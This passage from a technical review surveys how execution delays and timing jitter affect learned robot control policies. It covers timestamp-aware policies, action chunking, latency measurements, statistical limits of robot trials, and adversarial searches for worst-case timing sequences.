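A policy with memory could infer the interval from how the robot has moved. Sandha and colleagues tested this with recurrent networks, which reached 974 under domain randomisation and 1,278 with the timing inputs. Memory recovered about a third of the gain from the timing inputs, and the recurrent networks needed roughly four times as many training iterations.

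On the physical car, added waiting time held the delay at 20, 60 or 100 ms, while the camera's interval varied on its own between 25 and 45 ms. At each delay, three trained models of each kind made 24 attempts in total to complete a lap.

| Delay | Laps completed with timing inputs | Laps completed with domain randomisation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| 60 ms | 17 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
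| 100 ms | 13 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

If the two methods were equally good, a gap of six laps or more would appear in about one experiment in seven at each of the two longer delays. Pooling those delays reduces the chance to about one in forty, but the attempts came from only three models of each kind and so were not fully independent. The policies' behaviour on the simulated track also supports the result. Those with timing inputs slowed from an average of 1.50 to 1.40 m/s as the delay rose, mostly on the curves, while the others kept the same speed.

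The car trials compared constant delays. In simulation, Sandha and colleagues also varied the delay randomly at every step to imitate other programs sharing the processor, and the timing inputs still helped. But a real policy can measure only delays that have already ended. Those delays predict the next one well when the processor has slowed down because it is hot, but poorly when an interruption begins just after the policy has chosen its command.

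### Timestamps for observations and actions

*Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) extends the idea by giving every observation and action its own time. Its policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of from rewards. The baseline, Diffusion Policy, starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Diffusion Policy identifies each observation and action by its place in a sequence, while Chronos Policy uses the time when a sensor captured the observation and the time when the action should run.

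Its network is a transformer, which determines how strongly one item influences another by comparing two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k. Chronos Policy rotates pairs of these numbers by angles proportional to the item's time. The comparison of item i with item j becomes

qᵢᵀ R(tⱼ − tᵢ) kⱼ,

where R is the rotation, so only the elapsed time matters. The rotations have periods between 0.1 and 2 seconds. At the longest period, a 20 ms gap between two images gives an angle of 3.6 degrees and a 200 ms gap gives 36 degrees, even if the images occupy the same two places in the sequence.

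If the robot requests a chunk at time t and expects a delay d, the j-th action (counting from zero) has the time t + d + jΔ, where Δ is the fixed interval between actions. A longer expected delay therefore makes the network generate actions for later moments. During training, Wang, Clark and Song randomly varied the sensor rates, sensor delays and start of the chunk, but kept the true timestamps.

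In the Conveyor task, a simulated robot picks objects from a belt that moves at varying speeds. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 450 episodes that succeeded.

| Timing in the test | Diffusion Policy | Random timing in training | Timestamps only | Timestamps and random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 73.1 | 53.6 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Sensors at 12.5–33 Hz, up to 50 ms late | 15.6 | 60.9 | 67.1 | 77.6 |
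| Sensors at 1–50 Hz, up to 100 ms late | 0.0 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 45.6 |
| Inference delay of 0–100 ms | 14.2 | 47.3 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Inference delay of 0–200 ms | 1.8 | 19.6 | 69.3 | 76.4 |
| Wide sensor variation and 0–200 ms | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.7 | 32.7 |

Random timing without timestamps helped under most disturbances but lowered success by almost 20 points at normal timing. It lowered success in every condition of a second task, in which the robot pivots an object using vision and touch, including a drop from 61.6 to 29.8 per cent at normal timing. This agrees with Sandha and colleagues' findings, which came from a different training method and different tasks. On Conveyor, the full method also did well with inference delays of up to 200 ms, although its training included start delays of only up to 100 ms.

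In simulation, the policy received the injected inference delay as its expected delay d, an advantage that a robot lacks. On the real robot, Wang, Clark and Song estimated the delay from earlier requests and discarded actions whose time had already passed. The three tasks were placing a cup on a moving saucer, inserting a peg and pivoting an object. The disturbed trials combined irregular sensor timing with an extra inference delay of 0 to 200 ms. A partial success counts as half in these scores.

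| Robot task | Trials per score | Diffusion Policy, normal → disturbed | Chronos Policy, normal → disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cup | 10 | 50 → 30 | 80 → 55 |
| Peg insertion | 10 | 95 → 45 | 100 → 65 |
| Pivoting | 20 | 52.5 → 52.5 | 75 → 75 |

Chronos Policy scored higher throughout, but the robot trials give much weaker evidence of robustness than the simulations do. On the moving cup, the disturbance lowered its score by 25 points and Diffusion Policy's by 20. Chronos Policy already led on this task at normal timing, when the robot still had its natural delays. Each score comes from ten trials, so differences of this size are uncertain.

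The method still assumes a fixed action rate, which was 20 Hz in all the simulated tasks, and Wang, Clark and Song leave variable rates to future work. It can account for a chunk that starts late, but they did not test irregular intervals between actions within a chunk.

### Letting the policy choose how long to hold a command

In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed control rate with a policy that outputs both a command a and the number of steps n for which the robot holds it. The reward for each decision is the sum of the n ordinary rewards, discounted as usual, minus a fixed penalty c for issuing a new command. A large c encourages long holds. They trained the policies in simulation with PPO and ran them without further training on a radio-controlled car with a 30 Hz base rate and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot with a 50 Hz base rate.

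Most versions matched the reward of a fixed-rate policy while issuing less than half as many commands on the car and about half as many on the Go1. When someone pushed the standing Go1, its policy went from 16.7 commands per second to 50, then returned to 16.7 once the robot was stable. A conventional joint controller below the policy kept running at its usual rate, so the robot still had some feedback while the policy held a command.

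The version that could hold a command for up to ten steps performed well in simulation but clearly worse on the real car, where ten steps last a third of a second. Sukhija and colleagues attribute this to errors in the simulated physics, which accumulate for longer when no new command corrects them. A missed deadline also lengthens a hold, so a simulator may underestimate the effect of missing one.

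But TARC's policy chooses the duration before the hold begins. It can select a long hold when the robot is stable and a short one during a fall, whereas a scheduler's delays may come at the worst moment. Sukhija and colleagues did not change the durations unexpectedly, so their trials don't measure tolerance to jitter.

### Buffered actions between a slow network and a fast loop

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One inference may take 100 ms or more, while the robot needs a command every 20 ms. The usual solution is to generate a chunk of actions, store it in a buffer, and have a fast local loop read one action per period.

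A simple system pauses at the end of each chunk until the next one arrives. If the network computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one, the robot keeps moving, but the new chunk may not continue the old one. The old plan might take the arm above an obstacle and the new one below it, so switching halfway causes a violent jump.

Real-time chunking prevents most of these jumps. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) describe it in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* for models that, like Diffusion Policy, refine random numbers into actions. If inference takes d steps, the robot will execute d more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the algorithm fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to those values and generates the rest to fit them. It also pulls the later overlapping actions towards the old plan, with a smaller weight for actions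 further ahead. Because the next delay is unknown, the algorithm estimates it as the longest of several recent delays.

In the robot trials, each chunk contained 50 actions at 20 ms intervals, or one second of movement. The model took 97 ms and the local network added 10 to 20 ms, for a total delay of about six steps. Across six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and folding laundry, an extra 100 or 200 ms of delay did not reduce throughput, the amount of work completed per unit of time. When the robot paused between chunks, throughput fell steadily as the delay grew. At these delays, two methods that averaged overlapping chunks shook the robot strongly enough to trigger its protective stop.

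The buffer removes the execution jitter that variable inference time would otherwise cause. The local loop has an action to execute at each 20 ms step whether inference takes 80 or 120 ms. Jitter in the local loop remains, and Black and colleagues do not analyze timing errors shorter than one step.

The actions also still come from an old observation. If the robot starts a new inference every 25 steps and each takes 6 steps, it uses the 7th to 31st actions of each chunk. The first of these runs 120 ms after the camera image it is based on, and the last runs 600 ms after it. If an object slips just after the robot captures an image, the next inference starts up to 500 ms later and takes another 120 ms, so the arm may take 620 ms to react. With 200 ms of extra delay, this rises to about 820 ms. Five of the six tasks let the robot retry until the time limit, which probably helps explain why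 the added delay did so little harm.

More frequent inference shortens the reaction time, but the smoothing takes computing time. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports that the calculation that fits a new chunk to the old one made inference take 1.79 times as long for a similar model, so the delay rose from three 50 ms steps to six.

A delay longer than the estimate causes two further problems. The robot continues along the old chunk beyond the fixed part, so the new chunk may no longer match the robot's position. If the delay continues, the buffer runs out, which *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls action exhaustion. In the example above, 25 actions remain when inference starts, so the buffer is empty after 500 ms. To prevent this, SAIL, a system for running learned movements faster than in the demonstrations, sets a minimum time per action equal to the delay divided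 by the number of usable actions in a chunk. With a delay of 300 ms and ten usable actions, each must last more than 30 ms. The buffer can still run out if a delay exceeds the value used in that calculation. A position-controlled arm can then stop and wait, but a walking robot cannot stop mid-step.

In their robot trials, Wang, Clark and Song also added real-time chunking to Diffusion Policy. Under extra inference delay alone, this addition raised the score by 10 points on the moving cup and peg insertion tasks, and by 25 on pivoting. Under irregular sensor timing alone, it lowered the peg insertion score from 65 to 40. Real-time chunking connects chunks smoothly but gives the policy no information about when its sensors took their readings.

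### Measured execution times

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 vision-language-action models, one of them in two versions, on two computers suitable for robots. Median inference times ranged from 77 ms to 6.3 seconds on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor and from 114 ms to 17.9 seconds on an AMD computer. On the Jetson, only 10 of the 19 versions produced actions fast enough for a 20 Hz robot, even though each inference supplied a chunk of actions. Better software cut one model's time on the Jetson from 318 to 44 ms.

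These medians come from at most 100 calls with the same images each time. When Xu, Tan and colleagues used 24 different images from one episode, the inference time of four versions varied by 12 to 122 per cent. Those models produce longer outputs for some scenes than for others, so a timing test with one stored image misses this variation.

Inference is also only part of the delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) gives measurements for each stage on a real robot.

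| Stage | Mean ± spread |
|---|---|
| Image capture to the camera's timestamp | 17.7 ± 1.8 ms |
| Camera's timestamp to arrival at the computer | 32.8 ± 3.3 ms |
| Inference, over 620 calls | 61.6 ± 6.2 ms |
| Command to physical motion | 15.3 ± 5.4 ms |

These stages take about 127 ms in total, of which inference is slightly less than half. A system that compensates only for inference time would treat its images as much newer than they are.

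The operating system can produce much longer tails. *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026) reports tests on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer, under heavy load. The flight-control program had to run within 4 ms. With the default scheduler of standard Linux, the longest scheduling delay exceeded 9.4 ms. Giving the program high real-time priority reduced the maximum to 1.8 ms, and two other real-time schedulers kept it below 0.5 ms. With PREEMPT_RT, a version of Linux that lets urgent programs interrupt most of the system's own work, the same three real-time schedulers had maximum delays between 0.18 and 0.22 ms. The scheduling settings changed the longest delay by a factor of about 50.

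Small timing shifts can matter in a fast loop. Suppose an arm expects a new target position every millisecond, and a workstation calculates one target for a moment 0.2 ms too late. That target lies too far along the path, so the commanded speed is 20 per cent too high for one step and 20 per cent too low for the next. *Keeping the Franka Emika Panda alive* (2026) describes this distortion on an industrial research arm. Calculating each target from the robot's own timestamps eliminated all violations in the tests. This requires a formula for the whole planned path and an external loop that runs exactly at the robot's rate.

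Medians, spreads and maxima omit the order of the delays, so they cannot show the clusters of long delays discussed in the previous section. Such clusters could occur when heat slows a robot's processor for minutes. To measure them, researchers need the full sequence of timestamps recorded under realistic load. They can then calculate how strongly each delay predicts the next and find the longest run of late commands.

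### Why the longest observed delay is not a bound

Suppose an engineer records n inference times and uses the longest as the jitter bound or deadline. If the times are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, each of the first n + 1 calls is equally likely to be the slowest, so the next call exceeds the recorded maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). Over the next n calls, the probability of at least one new maximum is one half. A test of 620 calls, like the one above, covers less than a minute of continuous inference, so a longer delay would have an even chance of occurring in the following minute.

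The same reasoning applies to the delay estimate in real-time chunking. If the algorithm stores ten independent delays, the next one exceeds them all about once in 11 calls. Rounding delays to whole steps makes this rarer, because many delays are then equal.

Longer tests help, but slowly. If n independent calls all finish within a time limit, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the probability of exceeding it is about 3/n. A 250 Hz loop completes 900,000 cycles in an hour, so an hour without a late cycle is still compatible with an average of about one late cycle every 20 minutes. If late cycles cluster, the hour contains fewer independent observations and the conclusion is weaker.

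This calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. A new camera driver, a hotter room or a scene that makes the network produce a longer output can cause delays that could not have appeared in earlier tests. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that caches and other features of modern processors often give execution times a long tail, so a tight upper bound is hard to find and a safe one may be far above typical times. Static analysis of the program and hardware can supply a bound even if the slowest run was never observed.

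### What robot trials can establish

A single failure on a robot proves that the policy can fail within the stated timing bounds, provided the logged timing stayed within them. Successful trials are much weaker evidence of robustness. Chronos Policy inserted the peg in all ten trials at normal timing, but if the trials were independent, that result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. This limit applies only to the mixture of timings in the trials, not to timing chosen by an adversary.

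None of these robot trials searched for the most harmful timing sequence. Sandha and colleagues held the delay constant, and Black and colleagues did the same, apart from natural variation. Wang, Clark and Song drew the delay at random, and Sukhija and colleagues let the policy set the intervals. A program between the policy and the motors can bring a trial closer to the worst case by imposing a chosen sequence, such as alternating short and long delays, and can log when each command takes effect.

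Trying every sequence is impractical even for short periods. If each of 20 commands can be on time or late, there are about a million sequences, and testing them all at 30 seconds per trial would take a year of continuous operation. That covers only one starting position of the robot, and the most harmful sequence may depend on the starting position. Researchers can run these trials much faster in a simulator, then test on the robot whether the worst sequences they find also cause failures there.

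## Searching for the worst timing with an adversary

If each of a thousand commands can be either on time or late, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible timing sequences, far too many to simulate. A learning algorithm can instead act as the timing adversary and search for the sequences that do the most harm.

### The adversary's decision problem

Suppose each command should take effect at the moment of the reading it is based on, but may be up to J late, where J is at most one period h. At step k, the plant is in state x_k, the actuator is applying the previous command u_(k−1), and the policy issues u_k = π(x_k). The adversary sees x_k and u_(k−1) and picks a delay t_k between 0 and J, during which the actuator keeps applying u_(k−1).

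Because the policy is fixed, x_k determines the new command. The next state therefore depends only on x_k, u_(k−1) and t_k, plus chance. This makes the pair (x_k, u_(k−1)) the state of an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the action is the lateness and the reward is the policy's reward with its sign reversed. If W(x,u) is the lowest return that the adversary can force from state x while the actuator applies u, then

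W(x,u) = min over t from 0 to J of E[ r(x,u,t) + γ W(x', π(x)) ],

where r(x,u,t) is the reward during the period and x' is the state at its end. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, use the same reduction for an adversary that alters the values of commands. The original policy becomes part of the environment, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the best adversary. If the policy has a memory, the adversary's state must include it, and if a command can be more than one period late, the state must include every pending command.

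For a plant with two state variables and one command, a grid with 100 values of each has a million points, and a computer can apply the equation to all of them repeatedly until W stops changing. HalfCheetah has 23 variables in all, so the same grid would have 10⁴⁶ points, and a neural network has to estimate W from samples instead.

The small robot from earlier sections shows why the adversary has to plan ahead. Its period is 20 ms, its command sets its speed, and its policy is u = −50x. Suppose commands can be up to 6 ms late, and the robot starts at 1 with its motor off and must not go far beyond the target at 0. A greedy adversary, which makes the next error as large as it can, delays the first command by 6 ms. The robot reaches 0.3 after one period and overshoots to −0.21 after two. An adversary that plans two steps ahead lets the first command arrive on time, so the robot reaches the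 target at full speed. It then delays the command to stop by 6 ms, and the robot overshoots to −0.3.

The worst case defined in the first section fixes the whole timing sequence in advance. If chance affects the plant, an adversary that observes the state can do more harm, for example by waiting for a gust of wind before adding a delay. An ordinary scheduler does not observe the robot, but delays can still depend on the robot's situation, for example when a network produces a longer output for a complicated scene.

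Training the policy against the adversary turns the problem into a two-player game. The policy tries to maximise the return that the adversary tries to minimise:

max over π, min over ν, of R(π,ν),

where ν is the adversary's rule for choosing the lateness. Each player's environment now changes whenever the other learns, which makes this training less stable than a search against a fixed policy.

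### Limits on the adversary

The simplest limit lets the adversary make each step late by any amount up to J, regardless of the other steps. This matches the guarantee from a worst-case scheduling calculation. The adversary can use the full J at every step, so at 50 Hz with J = 6 ms, the lateness can total 6 seconds over 1,000 steps.

A limit per episode caps the total delay. With a budget of 60 ms, the adversary can make ten commands 6 ms late or sixty commands 1 ms late. Its state must include the remaining budget, because the adversary may do better by saving delay until the robot is off balance. This kind of budget suits a hostile source of delay with limited power, but the delays from a busy processor have no fixed total. How strict the limit is also depends on the length of the episode, since 60 ms restricts the adversary much less over 20 steps than over 1,000. A weakly-hard constraint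 avoids this dependence because it limits the misses in every window of consecutive computations.

A limit on the rate of change prevents large jumps in lateness between steps. If the lateness can change by at most 0.5 ms per step, it takes at least 12 steps to rise from 0 to 6 ms, so the adversary can no longer alternate between the extremes, the kind of pattern that destabilised Schwarzmann and Lunze's loop. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) studies this kind of limit for an adversary that changes a parameter of the environment. Some of the policies it trains receive the parameter, some receive the previous state and command, and some receive only the present state. Under a rate limit, the last lateness helps predict the next, so timing inputs like those of Sandha and colleagues should be especially useful. The limit suits a processor that slowly heats up, but not interruptions, which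 can raise the lateness from 0 to 6 ms in a single step.

Each added limit leaves the adversary fewer timing sequences to choose from, so a policy that withstands an adversary with a small budget may still fail against one limited only by J.

### What a failed search means

Every harmful sequence that a search finds gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. If an adversary pushes the return down to 700, the true worst case is 700 or lower, apart from sampling error. A search that finds no harmful sequence doesn't give a lower bound, because a better search might still find one.

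Nie and colleagues' results show how large the gap can be. They took policies trained with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous commands, and altered the commands in four ways, each within the same bound. Two methods added random values, one of them always at the largest permitted size. The other two each used a learned critic to choose the most harmful alteration. The ordinary critic estimates the return as if no further disturbance will follow, while the adversary-aware critic estimates it as if the worst alterations will continue. The table gives average returns.

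| Task | No alteration | Random | Random, largest size | Ordinary critic | Adversary-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

Random alterations had almost no effect on Ant, so a tester who tried nothing else might have called the policy robust. A search using the ordinary critic found a loss of 38 per cent. The strongest search found a loss of 87 per cent, though the worst possible loss may be larger.

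These experiments changed the values of commands but not their timing. A search over timing can fail for the same reasons and a few more. If the adversary earns a reward only when the robot falls, and none of its early attempts causes a fall, it has nothing to learn from. If it can choose only 0, 3 or 6 ms, it misses any sequence that depends on 4 ms. It may also never encounter the starting position from which the policy is fragile. Running the search first on a loop with a known weakness is a useful check. On Zhang's linear loop, for example, it should find the pattern of two short intervals and one long one. If the search passes this check, a later failure to find a damaging sequence is stronger evidence that the policy is robust, but does not prove it.

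### Blocking updates altogether

In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) train an adversary to block control updates, as wireless interference can. During a block, the actuator holds the last command it received.

The simulated plants were a pendulum, CartPole and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each had four fixed controllers. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a conventional linear controller, which updated its command at every tick. A tick lasted 50 ms for the pendulum and 40 ms for the other two plants. The other three controllers were trained with reinforcement learning and had a safety override. Like TARC's policy, they chose how long to hold each command, here up to eight ticks.

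The adversary either lets the next update through or blocks the channel for one to eight ticks, then decides again. It is rewarded when the plant is far from its target or crashes, meaning that an angle or a position passes a set limit, and penalised for time spent blocking. Haroon and colleagues compared the adversary with two simpler schedules. One blocks for four ticks at every other decision, whatever the plant is doing. The other is greedy and blocks for eight ticks whenever a one-tick prediction shows the plant moving further from its target.

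The learned adversary crashed all twelve combinations of plant and controller in every test episode. The simpler schedules also crashed the nine learned controllers every time, but they did not reliably crash the LQR. Each table entry gives the share of episodes that ended in a crash and the average blocked time in those episodes.

| LQR on | Regular bursts | Greedy blocking | Learned adversary |
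|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3%, 1.40 s | 87%, 1.08 s | 100%, 1.14 s |
| CartPole | 0% | 95%, 0.89 s | 100%, 0.88 s |
| Drone | 100%, 1.99 s | 58%, 2.07 s | 100%, 0.76 s |

On the pendulum and CartPole, the learned adversary behaves much like the greedy one, starting at once and blocking without a break, but unlike the greedy one, it never fails. On the drone, it usually waits one tick and often splits its blocking into more than one burst. The drone can crash by tilting, drifting sideways or leaving its height range, and Haroon and colleagues think these three routes leave more room for clever timing. Against one learned CartPole controller, though, the adversary also waited, letting the pole drift for about 0.24 seconds and then blocking continuously until the pole fell at 0.56 seconds. Greedy blocking took 0.64 seconds and regular bursts took 1.32.

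One learned CartPole controller fell in 31 per cent of episodes without any adversary, so its crashes are weaker evidence of the effect of blocking. Regular bursts crashed two of the learned drone controllers after about 0.6 seconds of blocking, while the learned adversary needed 1.07 and 1.24 seconds. The adversary's search had therefore missed schedules that needed less blocking.

The adversary did not need precise information. Haroon and colleagues retrained it against one drone controller, once with noise in its observations larger than the drone's typical initial state, and once with access to positions but not speeds. In both cases, it still caused a crash in every episode.

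### A lower bound on blocked updates

Haroon and colleagues also calculate how many updates an adversary must block at the very least. They measure how far the plant is from its target with a Lyapunov function, V(x) = xᵀPx. The plant starts with V = V₀ and can crash only if V reaches V_crit. Let G₁ be the largest factor by which the square root of V can grow in one tick without new commands. After N blocked ticks,

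V ≤ V₀ G₁^(2N).

The proof assumes that every update that gets through makes V smaller, so spreading the blocked ticks out cannot help the adversary exceed this value. A crash requires V₀ G₁^(2N) to be at least V_crit, and taking logarithms gives

N ≥ log(V_crit/V₀) / (2 log G₁),

rounded up to a whole number. For the pendulum, log(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29 and G₁ is 1.22, so N is at least 8.3, which means nine ticks.

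To test the bound, the team blocked the LQR's updates continuously from the start of each episode and recorded how many blocked ticks it took to crash at least 95 of 100 episodes.

| Plant | G₁ | log(V_crit/V₀) | Predicted minimum | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.22 | 3.29 | 9 | 30 |
| CartPole | 1.23 | 1.02 | 3 | 30 |
| Drone | 1.26 | 2.21 | 5 | over 80 |

The drone test stopped at 80 ticks, where 91 per cent of episodes crashed. The measurements should be higher than the predictions, because the bound assumes that the plant always moves in the direction that increases V fastest, whereas the test uses typical starting states and requires a crash in nearly all of them. The learned adversary's averages of about 23, 22 and 19 ticks are also well above the minimum.

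The predictions use the average V₀ over 100 starts, so individual episodes can fall below them. If a CartPole episode starts with twice the average V₀, the predicted minimum falls from three ticks to one.

The bound also applies to a linear model in which the actuator holds the command that suits the plant at rest at its target. If the actuator holds a different command, that command also pushes the plant. In the one-state loop dx/dt = x + u with u = −3x, a tick of 0.1 seconds and a crash at a distance of 5, the formula gives at least 17 blocked ticks from x = 1. But if the command −3 gets through at x = 1 and the adversary blocks the next 13 updates, the held command drives the state to −5.1. Haroon and colleagues note this extra push and rely on the measured margin to cover it, which it did for all three plants. For another plant, an engineer would have to add the push to the calculation.

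A long blockage is a different threat from small bounded jitter. The learned adversary had to block updates for 0.76 to 1.14 seconds to crash the LQR, and the plant moved almost without feedback during that time. With lateness of up to 6 ms in a 20 ms period, every new command still acts for at least 14 ms, so any harm must come from small errors that reinforce one another over many steps. The bound cannot rule out such harm. Jitter blocks no updates, so N is zero, but the proof no longer applies if a late update fails to make V smaller. Conversely, a loop that tolerates all jitter within a period may still fail when it loses twenty updates in a row.

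### Replacing sensor data with older data

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, study an adversary that interferes with readings rather than commands. Their split temporal adversary acts on driving policies in the simulator CARLA. A policy receives a camera image and numbers for the car's speed and planned route. At each step, the adversary can replace either the image or the numbers with those from ten steps earlier. The replacement is a real reading, but it no longer matches the other input. The adversary sees the command that the policy would have given and is rewarded only for collisions. It can make up to 30 replacements in an episode, which lasts at most 50 steps.

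The four policies had trained on correctly timed data and were not updated afterwards. Three came from the reinforcement learning methods PPO, soft actor-critic and DARRL, and the fourth used a vision-language model. The fourth policy's written instruction does not change, so only its images could be out of date. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Policy | No interference | Old data at random, one input | Old data at random, all inputs | Altered values | Old data at chosen moments |
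|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| Soft actor-critic | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Vision-language | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 62 |

Replacing one input at random moments had no clear effect on any policy, although it used nearly the whole budget. But making the same kind of replacement at chosen moments raised the PPO policy's collision rate about fivefold, with an average of 24 replacements per episode.

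The "altered values" adversary also learns when to act, but it changes the content of the readings. It harmed the DARRL policy more than old data did. The two did about equal harm to soft actor-critic, since the gap of 1.4 points is well within chance when each figure comes from 250 episodes. Neither test can therefore replace the other.

Xiong and Chang prove that old data for an input can change a command by at most the policy's sensitivity to that input times the change in the input over the ten steps. This resembles the formula for a late command, where the harm depends on the change between successive commands. Old images of a parked car in an empty street are harmless because the car looks the same ten steps later.

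*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses similar terms for a different problem. It considers a compromised scheduler that delays reward signals while a policy is still learning. Even if the rewards stay in order, the delay leads the algorithm to credit the wrong actions and learn a bad policy. The simulated environment runs on time throughout, and nothing is delayed after training.

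*Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) describes "strategically-timed" attacks, which corrupt observations at selected moments. A simulated robot arm's score fell from 30.2 to 22.8 when the moments were random, and to 4.2 when they were the most effective ones. These attacks don't delay commands, so a policy that withstands them may still fail when commands take effect late.

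### Late commands as altered commands

Research on altered commands is much more developed than research on late ones, and the two problems are close when the period is short. If a command is late by t, the old command acts for a fraction t/h of the period, so the plant moves roughly as if it had received

(1 − t/h) u_k + (t/h) u_(k−1)

on time. For the small robot, whose command sets its speed, this is exact.

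In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) define two games in which an adversary alters the policy's commands. In one, the plant receives the mixture (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the policy's command and ā is any command the adversary chooses. In the other, the adversary's command replaces the policy's with probability α at each step. They relate the mixture to a constant disturbance, such as a heavier robot, and the replacement to sudden events, such as a push.

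The first game can represent a late command if α = J/h and ā includes the old command. If J = 6 ms and h = 20 ms, for example, α is 0.3. The adversary can then imitate a lateness of 6 ms by choosing ā = u_(k−1), and 3 ms by choosing a command halfway between the old and the new. If the mixture formula is exact and the policy is deterministic, the adversary can reproduce every permitted lateness, so a proven lower bound on the return in Tessler and colleagues' game would also hold for late commands.

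That floor may be far too low. When the robot stands at its target and keeps commanding zero speed, lateness has no effect, but the adversary in the mixing game can still add 30 per cent of full speed in either direction. A policy can also protect itself against lateness by changing its commands gradually, but this does not weaken the mixing adversary. Training in the mixing game therefore does not directly reward the smooth commands that would help most against lateness.

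The replacement game resembles missed deadlines, with the old command in place of ā. In the game, the adversary chooses the replacement, but it occurs at random times. When deadlines are missed, the replacement is always the old command, and the worst case depends on when the misses occur.

The mixture formula becomes less accurate as the period gets longer. If the command sets the robot's acceleration, the old command acts first and so has more time to affect the position than the new one. When the new command is late by one fifth of a period, the effect on the speed matches a mixture with weight 0.2 on the old command, but the effect on the position matches a weight of 0.36, so no single mixture gives both. For a change in command of 10 m/s², the mixture with weight 0.2 gets the position wrong by 0.3 mm at a period of 20 ms and by 32 mm at 200 ms.

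A sharper case is a robot at rest that is switched from accelerating forward at 10 m/s² to accelerating backward at 10 m/s², with the new command arriving halfway through a 200 ms period. The robot speeds up for 100 ms, brakes for 100 ms and ends 10 cm further forward, where it may have hit something. The formula predicts no movement, because the mixture of the two commands is zero. Commands that are choices rather than quantities, such as "fire the left engine" and "fire the right engine", have no average at all. If the lateness exceeds one period, or the readings shift, the plant's movement depends on more than two commands or on an interval other than h.

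Tessler and colleagues also prove that the best policy in the mixing game may need to randomise, so that the adversary cannot predict its command. Whether randomising would help against lateness depends on whether the adversary knows the new command before choosing its delay.

Their experiments provide little evidence about timing. They trained policies on MuJoCo tasks against a learned adversary, then tested them with unfamiliar masses and with random commands replacing some of the policy's own. In most tasks, both games produced better policies than ordinary training, even without disturbance. On the inverted pendulum, training in the replacement game made the policy worse. One explanation Tessler and colleagues offer is that too strong an adversary prevents the policy from learning to balance the pole.

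### Training against the worst timing

The experiment closest to minimax training against late commands is in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022). A simulated spacecraft lands by firing one of three engines or none. During training, an adversary chooses at every step how late the policy's command will be, from zero to ten whole steps. The method did better than the baselines, particularly at delays of zero to three steps. Its success depended on a coefficient that tunes the training game. Policies were not robust at 0, highly robust at 0.4 and 0.5, and too cautious at 0.6 and 1.0.

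The test was much milder than the training. It kept the delay constant throughout each episode, and the results cover only delays up to four steps, because every method scored poorly beyond that. As the linear examples show, a controller can tolerate each constant delay and still fail when the delays vary. The return under the most harmful sequence is therefore unknown, as is the effect of jitter shorter than one step.

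A search of preprints since 2025 for adversarially chosen delays found no policy trained against the worst execution jitter within a period. It returned only two papers, including *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), and both delay the feedback a learner receives, not the commands it sends. The search also missed the papers by Haroon and colleagues and by Xiong and Chang, so it is weak evidence that no such work exists. Haroon and colleagues kept their controllers fixed and name training the controller and adversary together as a next step.

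Recent work on altered commands suggests how such training might go. Nie and colleagues do not train a separate adversary. They give the algorithm the adversary-aware critic described above, which learns from

Q_adv(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s', a' + δ) ],

where a' is the policy's next command and δ the alteration. The policy then improves a weighted combination of this estimate and the ordinary one. On Ant, the return under the strongest alteration rose from 719 to 2,853, and the return without alteration rose from 5,548 to 6,228. The gains elsewhere were smaller, from 740 to 1,172 on Walker2d and from 2,941 to 3,228 on HalfCheetah.

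In the same comparison, policies trained with Tessler and colleagues' two games did badly on Ant, with a return of 705 even without alteration. The original paper, by contrast, reported better performance in most tasks. The two studies used different base algorithms and settings, so the conflict mainly indicates that training with a separate adversary is sensitive to such choices.

For timing, the algorithm would minimize over the lateness t instead of δ, and the critic would need the previous command as an input. This minimum should be easier to find because t is a single number, while δ on Ant has eight components, one for each joint motor. The algorithm could compare a dozen values of t between 0 and J.

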